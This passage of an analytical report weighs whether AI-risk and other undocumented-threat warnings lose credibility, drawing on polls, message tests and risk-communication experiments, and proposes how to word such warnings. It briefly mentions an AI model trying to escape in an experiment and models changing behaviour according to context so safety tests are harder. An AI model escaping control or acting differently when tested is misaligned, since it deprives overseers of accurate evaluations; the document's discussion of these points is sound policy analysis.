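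Hastings-Woodhouse then asked on Twitter for examples. Nobody sent one that met her standard, but she thought some of the complaints had merit. A 2023 report from The Future Society, a non-profit, treated models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations as a possible threat to humanity's existence if they turned out to have seriously wrong goals. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download. Hastings-Woodhouse called the low limit a mistake that contributed to a cry-wolf effect. Someone else said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above the same limit risked causing human extinction and had demanded that companies delete them all. She could not confirm this but found it believable, and considered it the clearest case of crying wolf.

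She was less sure about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that an AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at almost any time but refuses to give a date. She accepted that people are entitled to be suspicious when the predicted date of a disaster can be postponed forever. She dismissed complaints about GPT-2 because the warning about it had concerned misuse, not catastrophe.

Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and her followers mostly share her views, as she admitted. The critics' failure to give examples is better evidence, because they had good reason to look for some, but she examined only five critics. The bigger weakness is that a warning without a date can't fail her standard. Her search suggests that well-known warners have made few dated predictions of catastrophe that failed. It can't show that they were right, or that their audience did not feel misled.

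Hastings-Woodhouse's definition of crying wolf also leaves out exaggeration. In the discussion that followed, a researcher complained that a popular social media account had implied that an AI model had tried to escape in real use, when it had done so only in an experiment. Another reader thought the account's summary was fair. Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that the account sensationalises but hesitated to call this crying wolf, and wondered whether her definition was too pedantic. It probably was, because the FBI's post about phone chargers made no failed prediction either, but it wrongly described a demonstration as though it were crime.

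She wrote that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that people like her cried wolf.

### Whether proposing a rule amounts to predicting a disaster

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that critics often misread calls for regulation as forecasts. Someone can want the government to inspect large models without predicting that those models will cause a catastrophe, just as people buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. By the forecasters' rule for when to warn, inspections that cost $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss are worth having if the chance of that loss is above 1%, so a person could propose them while fully expecting that no loss will occur.

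The distinction between warning that a disaster is possible and predicting one is sound, but some proposals make sense only if disaster is likely. Suppose that deleting the models would cost $50 billion and prevent a possible loss of $100 billion. Deletion is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 50%, so anyone who demands it is in effect making a prediction. Years of harmless use then count against that person's judgement, even if they made no explicit forecast, but count much less against someone who only asked for inspections.

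Readers may not notice the difference anyway. The 2023 letter proposed a pause, but it also said that AI could radically alter "the history of life on Earth", and many people will have remembered the second part.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". According to Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, customers who hear that AI could wipe out civilisation may assume it can handle their office email, and investors may assume it is worth an enormous amount. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, but accepts that the risks may be real.

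The first of Alexander's three replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared computing's highest award for the methods behind modern AI.

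This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the concern. It does not quite show that outsiders are as concerned as company employees, because Alexander gives no separate figure for the employees. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) instead says the agreement arose because the industry has set the terms of the debate and everyone else has absorbed them. That may be true of some journalists, but it is less plausible for a scientist who helped to invent the technology. Ball himself also mentions a well-known book of warnings that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

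Alexander's second reply is that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in a long discussion of the danger in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could be brought to cooperate on safety, which is close to what he asked for in September 2026. This makes it hard to believe that he made up his concern to sell Anthropic's products. But a sincere person can choose which warnings to publicise and when, and may not notice that the choice suits the company.

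People who gave up money are more convincing. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions too. Since nobody gives up shares in order to raise their price, this shows that they were sincere, though not that they were right.

Alexander's third reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He is probably right about ordinary consumers, since an advertising campaign would not normally aim to make the public want AI slowed down. Investors and business customers may react differently, but nobody seems to have compared a company's sales or funding before and after its warnings.

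A financial interest in AI does not reliably predict which side people take, either. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. At the conference where Roose spoke, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. Hastings-Woodhouse checked and found Victorian doctors who feared that trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers alarmed by deadly overhead wires, but nobody who had expected either technology to end the world. If a financial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, the same applies to reassurance from LeCun and Guo.

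The computer scientist Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He says companies could build useful AI products without moving towards any such danger, and should behave like ordinary makers of consumer goods. If he is right, that is a strong argument for building different products, but it does not show that the warnings about the present ones are false. A company that believed its product was dangerous would be wrong to keep quiet about it.

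Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a more damaging complaint, because anyone can check it. OpenAI published a much-repeated story about GPT-4 in the document released with the model. According to the magazine, the document left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. Such an omission makes a demonstration look more alarming than it was, whatever the company's motive.

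### Regulatory capture

In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses AI executives of trying to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies would write and that would hinder smaller or foreign competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests.

Safety rules can give large companies an advantage even if their leaders sincerely want the rules. If safety tests cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with $20 million spends half.

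Amodei's record only partly answers the charge of self-interest. In 2017 an adviser he had hired proposed that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei did not own a company then, so he was not trying to protect one. But a coalition of leading laboratories could also shut out newcomers, so the plan is consistent with both sincere and self-interested motives.

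Reading each proposed law and working out who would bear its costs would settle the question. Exempting small developers, for example, would remove most of the advantage in the example above. Even if a proposal favours those who wrote it, lawmakers can reject it and still believe the warning. Similarly, badly made spirits can blind people even if a brewery that lobbies for strict rules on home distilling may have selfish reasons.

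### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who sowed doubt about a danger that scientists had found. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by talking about so many possible future dangers that people overlook the present ones.

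*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this claim with three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

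The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result that the larger experiment that followed did not reproduce.

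*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to current harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. Neither study rules out distraction in governments, where a minister who can pass only one bill has to choose between current harms and existential risk, unlike a survey participant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

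The experiments also provide indirect evidence about credibility. By February 2024, participants had lived through almost a year of prominent extinction warnings, and new ones still raised their estimate of the danger. But Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning or report any measure of trust in the warner.

### Two tests of campaign messages

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious on which messages persuade people, gives a more discouraging result. In a first round of testing, Engagious told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because other people had warned of them, and this failed to make a plausible case. The test could not show whether the people giving the warnings had lost credibility, had never had much with these respondents, or were believable but too vague.

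Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest other reasons why such appeals fail. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. The researchers' message test with 1,063 respondents supported talking about nearer harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health. Most of the team work for campaigning or communications organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in it. If the researchers are right, people could trust a warner completely and still be unmoved by a warning of extinction.

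Researchers could easily test the crying-wolf accusation directly. They could show everyone the same warning but attribute it to a company's chief executive, an employee who gave up shares to leave, or an academic. Half of each group would also see a list of earlier AI warnings that had come to nothing. If the list lowered belief in the new warning, that would be a cry-wolf effect, and comparing the groups would show whose warnings lose the most credibility.

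### Belief in the danger and trust in the warners

The polls of 2026 are the best available guide to public opinion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Two more polls followed Coxon's resignation in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) appeared at the end of the month.

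| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds | Landymore |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI leaders' warnings of extinction are a marketing stunt | 26% | Landymore |
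| They have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| They are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| They have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | Gottfried and colleagues |

The first three rows do not show that belief in the danger rose during the year. A person can see a moderate chance of disaster without thinking it likely, and can be concerned about a small chance.

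The two Quinnipiac figures are more informative because they come from the same people. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust the leaders of AI companies, at least 47% must be in both groups. So nearly half of Americans, at a minimum, take the danger seriously but distrust some of the best-known people who warn of it.

It is reasonable to distrust AI leaders and still believe their warnings. A person who thinks AI executives are reckless may find their warnings more believable, just as people believe a factory owner who admits that the boiler might explode. The warnings could even cause the low trust, since a listener who believes that a company might kill everyone has a good reason to dislike the people who run it. Jones asserts that the public increasingly does not know what to believe, but he offers no measurement, and only about a quarter of respondents in the Politico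 poll dismissed the warnings as marketing.

Asking the same question repeatedly would give better evidence of lost credibility, because it shows change. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who said they were more concerned.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
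|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Roose thought people had begun to discount AI warnings by the end of 2024. If so, this concern might have fallen afterwards, but it did not. However, the question is about daily life, and other worries, such as job losses, could have kept the figure up. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

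The warnings of September 2026 do not seem to have changed general attitudes much either. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told another pollster that it was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

There is much less data on trust. The share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, but that measures trust in the government as a regulator, not as a source of warnings. None of these figures covers trust in the independent scientists who warn, although Alexander's argument depends on them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in late winter and again in early summer. Both rounds came before Coxon resigned,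 so they may provide a good baseline, and a third round could show what changed after the latest warnings.

Action is the third possible measure of credibility, but people who believe a warning do not always act on it. In the poll that Jain reports, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. They made up about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some may have doubted that politicians could do anything about the risk, and others may not have felt strongly about the answer they gave.

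### Public support and official dismissal

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On another question, 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% favoured slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

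Public support for AI safety policies is poor evidence that the warnings persuaded people. Engagious found that respondents supported all six of the safety policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A voter may want safety standards for AI because of job losses, privacy or a general dislike of technology companies.

President Trump took the opposite view from the public. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported on 14 September that he had played down concerns about AI and argued that the United States must beat China. Cupp writes in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue* that Trump called the fears "a hoax". Later that month he met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House and held a press briefing with them.

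Trump's remarks show that the warnings had not convinced him, or that he did not want to seem convinced. He may never have believed them, so his remarks do not show that they had lost credibility with him. The race with China also gives officials a reason to play down a danger in public even if they take it seriously in private. Evidence of lost credibility would have to come from officials who acted on one AI warning, saw nothing happen, and therefore ignored the next. Similarly, some European officials reportedly doubted the warning about Ukraine because they remembered Iraq.

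## How should a warning be worded when there are no cases yet?

Nobody seems to have tested different wordings of a warning about phone chargers or AI misuse. The closest experiments are about radiation from mobile phones and masts, where officials have also advised precautions even though there are no established cases of harm. The comparison is imperfect because researchers have demonstrated the charger attack, but nobody has established that phone signals within the legal limits harm anyone.

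### Precautionary advice about mobile phones

In 2000 a British expert group found that the balance of evidence showed no harm to health from phone signals, but recommended a precautionary approach until scientists knew more. Officials usually hope such precautions will calm people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether they do in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*.

In one experiment, 246 students and staff at the University of Innsbruck read about a debate over "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. The text said that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. Some participants also read about a precaution, which was either to keep exposure as low as possible, to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or to tighten the limits tenfold in some places, as Switzerland had done. These participants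 felt more threatened than those who did not read about a precaution, and it made little difference which precaution it was.

In the second experiment, which had 84 participants, the precaution was to let residents help decide where masts should go. Reading about it did not make people feel significantly more threatened, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health. In both experiments, half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the protection was sufficient. That sentence made no detectable difference to any of the answers.

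The precautions, rather than the admission of uncertainty, alarmed people. If officials say the limits are safe but recommend staying well below them, readers may reasonably suspect that the officials know of a risk they haven't disclosed, just as some commentators assumed the FBI had secret evidence about chargers.

Real advice seems to have had a similar effect in Britain. In *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,742 people about official leaflets on phones and health. About 15% had come across the one on mobile phones. People who knew of the leaflets were generally more concerned, though worried people may simply be more likely to notice them. In a follow-up, *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues asked 173 volunteers about each of the mobile phone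 leaflet's three recommendations, such as keeping calls short. Between 50% and 60% said that each one increased their concern, even though the same people tended to think precaution was worthwhile in principle.

*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* reports that by 2018 most studies had found that precautionary advice made the risk seem greater. It mentions an exception in which brochures about radiation raised concern whether or not they recommended precautions.

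The newest study is also much larger. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, randomly gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece one of three texts. The first said there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits, although some uncertainty remained. The second added ways to reduce one's own exposure. The third also explained the difference between precaution, which means acting before anyone has proved a risk, and prevention, which deals with a known risk. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

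| | Basic text | With practical advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about radiation from phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger to someone who takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Practical advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust, though people who read it thought that taking no precautions was more dangerous. The explanation, which the researchers had hoped would reassure people, left them more worried than the basic text did. Longer texts may make people think harder about a danger, or people may take the length as a sign that the danger is serious.

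The researchers suggest that earlier studies found more alarm because those studies described measures taken by authorities, whereas this one described steps readers could take themselves. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two directly. They also attributed the texts to a fictional agency and questioned people only once, right after reading, so the study can't show what happens to a real agency that issues such advice every year.

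### Admitting uncertainty in numbers and in words

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that the effect depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. In the first of their five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official figure, for example that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

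| | No uncertainty | Range | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The words lowered trust in both the number and its source, while the small drop with the range could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range did slightly lower trust in the number but had almost no effect on trust in the source. They then tried a range in a live article on the BBC News website. The 1,531 readers who answered questions noticed the uncertainty but trusted the statisticians no less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

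Someone warning of a threat with no recorded cases should therefore prefer a number to a vague "could". But statisticians calculated the unemployment range from survey data, whereas a 5% estimate for an unprecedented crime is somebody's judgement, and none of these experiments shows that people would trust both equally.

Admitting uncertainty seems to make little difference to trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect. The kind of uncertainty may matter a little. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) report that admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it.

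Readers' reactions vary around these averages. In studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Some of the difference comes from what people already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 601 Americans whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe, then told them that the vaccines either were or were not linked to a facial paralysis. Half also read that the evidence was uncertain. A second study asked 1,001 people about extreme weather and told them that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent. In both studies, admitting uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed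 with the evidence and raised it among people who did not.

If this also holds for warnings, people who already fear a threat will think less of an agency that admits there are no cases, while sceptics will think more of it. An agency that hears mainly from worried supporters could wrongly conclude that candour doesn't work. Lower trust did not always mean less influence. People who believed that extreme weather had increased rated a hedged report of more hurricanes as less trustworthy, but the hedge still made them less sure of the increase.

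### Telling people that the advice may change

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, showed 1,399 Americans four pieces of COVID-19 guidance, worded to emphasise either that the guidance had stayed the same or that it had changed. Some participants first read that scientists keep finding better evidence, so officials who follow the best evidence will end up changing their recommendations, and were asked to imagine being such an official. Participants then rated the trustworthiness of public health authorities from 1 to 7.

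| | Guidance stayed the same | Guidance changed |
|---|---|---|
| No message beforehand | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Message beforehand | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Emphasising the changes lowered trust by almost 0.4 points among people who had not read the message, but did no detectable harm among those who had. When the guidance was unchanged, people who had read the message gave slightly lower ratings than those who had not, though that difference could be chance.

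The message also came minutes before the reminder of the changes, while an agency's message would need to work for months or years. And a change in guidance differs from a danger that never appears. Caviola's Study 9 is closer to the second case, because its participants judged a warner more kindly after the danger failed to appear if the warner had said at the start that it was unlikely.

The opposite mistake is reassuring people about a danger that turns out to be real. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new vaccine had no link with heart inflammation, and then learned that the findings had changed. Trust held up better if the authority had expressed uncertainty at first.

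### Seven parts of a sound warning

These experiments and the cases of chargers, Y2K and AI suggest what a warning about an undocumented threat should contain.

| Part | What it does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers have demonstrated | Stops readers from taking a test for a crime | The charger warnings; no experiment |
| The number of known cases | Shows how far the evidence goes | Admitting gaps does little harm on average (Dries and colleagues) |
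| A probability and a period | Lets readers weigh the risk and later score the warner | Better decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment; numbers cost less trust than vague words (van der Bles and colleagues) |
| Who is at risk | Spares everyone else a needless precaution | Reasoning only |
| The precaution and its cost | Gives readers something practical to do | Greater confidence without less trust (Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues) |
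| What would change the assessment | Prepares people for a correction | Protected trust when guidance changed (Gretton and colleagues) |
| A date for review or withdrawal | Stops old warnings from piling up | Reasoning only |

Nobody appears to have tested the seven together. A warning with all of them is also fairly long, and the phone radiation study suggests that longer explanations can increase worry. A sensible compromise is to put the precaution and the number of cases in a short public message and the rest on a linked page.

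### The FBI's charger message, rewritten

The FBI's Denver office could have published this instead of its post about "bad actors", based on what was publicly known in April 2023. The 5% is invented because the bureau gave no figure.

> In tests since 2011, researchers have built phone chargers that can copy data or install malicious software. We know of no case in which a criminal has used one on the public. We think there is about a 5% chance that US police will confirm a case by April 2025. Current phones ask before they share data, so most people need only refuse that request and keep their phones up to date. People whom a government or a determined criminal might target should carry their own plug, which costs about $10. We will revise this advice if police find a rigged charger or if researchers bypass the request on current phones. Otherwise we will withdraw it in April 2025.

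The first two sentences undo the change from "security researchers" to "bad actors". The third gives critics and supporters a date for settling their argument. It also shows how small the danger is, because a 5% chance of even one confirmed case in two years, in a country of more than 330 million people, is almost no known risk to any one traveller.

The new version therefore gives most people a free precaution and recommends the plug only to those with more reason to worry, instead of telling everyone to avoid public chargers. When writing a warning this way, the agency will sometimes find that the general public does not need it.

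The last two sentences would have been useful in 2025, when the ChoiceJacking attack would have met the second condition. The agency could then have issued new advice for phones that lacked the fix and explained what had changed, without pretending that it had been right all along.

The short message could read, "Researchers have rigged phone chargers in tests, but we know of no criminal who has done it. If your phone asks to share data while it charges, refuse. We will review this advice by April 2025."

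### An invented warning about AI misuse, rewritten

Suppose an AI company announces: "Our latest model could let hackers shut down a city's water supply. Utilities must act now." It could instead have written the following, in which every detail is also invented.

> In March our model took control of the pumps in three of ten simulated water plants. A specialist chose the targets, and none of the plants had staff watching for intruders. Government testers repeated the exercise and succeeded in two of ten. We know of no real plant attacked this way. Five of our analysts estimated the chance of a confirmed attack anywhere in the world by next March. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 4%. The plants most at risk let staff log in over the internet with only a password. Adding a second proof of identity costs about $2,000 a plant. It stopped the attack in our tests and also stops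 thieves who have stolen a password. We will raise our estimate if the model gets past that protection or a plant reports a serious attempt, and lower it if the model fails against plants with ordinary monitoring. We will publish an update in September even if nothing has happened, and this warning will lapse next March unless we have new evidence.

The reworded warning replaces "could let hackers" with a test result and the test's conditions, so an engineer can see how much the simulation differs from a real plant. The company says "three of ten" rather than 30% because ten trials are too few for a percentage. If the simulated plants were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

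The new version separates the company's estimate of misuse from its test of capability and identifies whose judgement the estimate is. Instead of "utilities must act now", it describes the plants that should act and what acting would cost them.

A 4% chance of an attack does not by itself justify each plant spending $2,000 on a second proof of identity. If 10,000 plants are exposed and an attacker would hit only one, the average plant's chance of being the victim is four in a million. The spending would then be worthwhile only if an attack would cost the plant more than $500 million. The second proof is worth having mainly because it also stops ordinary thieves, and an honest warning has to include that reason.

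The last sentence means the company needs new evidence to renew the warning, whereas warnings usually stay in place until someone has evidence for ending them. This partly answers Herley's complaint that security advice only accumulates.

### What careful wording can cost

People may ignore a warning if it states that the evidence is weak. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports experiments in which people trusted health information less, and used it less in their decisions, when a label described the evidence as low or uncertain quality. Giving a reason for the label did not help. An official who needs people to act immediately may therefore be tempted to leave out the fact that there are no known cases.

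People should respond less to weak evidence than to strong evidence. They are wrong to do so only if they ignore a danger that justifies the precaution, and officials can address that better by recommending a less burdensome precaution than by making a stronger claim. If officials overstate the evidence and people find out, people will be less likely to believe them when they report a documented incident. When a danger is severe and urgent, the warning can begin with what to do and say how strong the evidence is in the next sentence.

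Numbers, by contrast, can make a guess look like a measurement. The analysts' range of 1% to 10% shows only how much five colleagues disagree, and all five may be making the same mistake. It helps to round the figure and say where it came from. If the analysts have no basis for any figure, they should say so instead, and name an observation that would give them one.

Publishing details may also help attackers. The invented warning identifies which plants are vulnerable because water companies need to know this to protect them, although a criminal could use it too. It leaves out how the model took control of the pumps. That method can be shared privately with the people who can fix the problem, as when the Georgia researchers told Apple about their charger before they published. But the public then can't check the demonstration and has to take the warner's word for it unless somebody independent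 has seen the details.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments face a version of this problem that better wording cannot solve. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge" (reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026). If governments act early, they may impose burdens to prevent a danger that does not exist. If they wait, people may be harmed before they act. According to One Giant Leap's summary, *The AI evidence dilemma*, the report argues that it isn't always possible to wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little is also risky.

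The *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) makes no specific policy recommendations and leaves the choice to governments.

The seven parts can at least show which evidence is missing. When AI companies said in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping novices to make biological weapons, they gave no deadline and no figure that the public could later check. They could have named a trial result that would lead them to relax the safeguards, such as several hundred novices doing no better at laboratory work with the model than without it. A government deciding whether to require such safeguards would then have known which trial to fund.

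### Outside tests, incident reports and preset triggers

Outside testing reduces the need to trust the warner. After the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, people no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone for the claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. An outside tester can also see details that would be dangerous to publish. Unlike a phone charger, though, an AI model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which makes safety testing harder.

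Incident reporting provides evidence about misuse that tests cannot. It also makes a lack of cases more informative. If a legal duty to report raised each incident's chance of becoming a verified case from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of 22 incidents would become a verified case would rise from about 20% to 90%. A year with no reports would then be good evidence that few incidents had happened.

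Such a scheme should count serious failed attempts, as CISA does for software flaws. It would still miss attacks that nobody notices. Developers can search their own logs for misuse, but they usually can't see what people do with downloaded models.

A preset trigger is a commitment to take a particular step if a particular thing happens, for example to restrict a model if novices using it pass a laboratory test. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would do $1 billion of harm if it is. Full precautions cost $100 million and prevent all the harm if people take them now. If people wait for the first incident, half the harm happens before the precautions work. Alternatively, they could spend $5 million now on preparations and an early-warning test, and only a tenth of the harm would happen.

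| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take full precautions now | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Wait for the first incident | $600 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Prepare, and act if the test gives notice | $205 million | $5 million | $15 million |

With these invented figures, the trigger costs least when the chance of danger is between about 1% and 48%. Having a useful option between acting fully and waiting makes the dilemma much less severe. But if the test wrongly set off the precautions in more than about 16% of the cases where the danger was not real, waiting for the first incident would cost less.

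An agreed threshold for issuing a warning also protects the official who has to raise the alarm. If no harm follows, an official who reported that a model had crossed the threshold will probably be blamed less than one who acted on personal judgement.

Good thresholds are hard to write, though. A statement published by AAP welcomes the expert report's attention to "if-then" safety commitments but calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. A company that sets its own threshold can also move it when a model comes close. The public has to trust the company not to, unless someone outside it holds the original wording and must approve any change.
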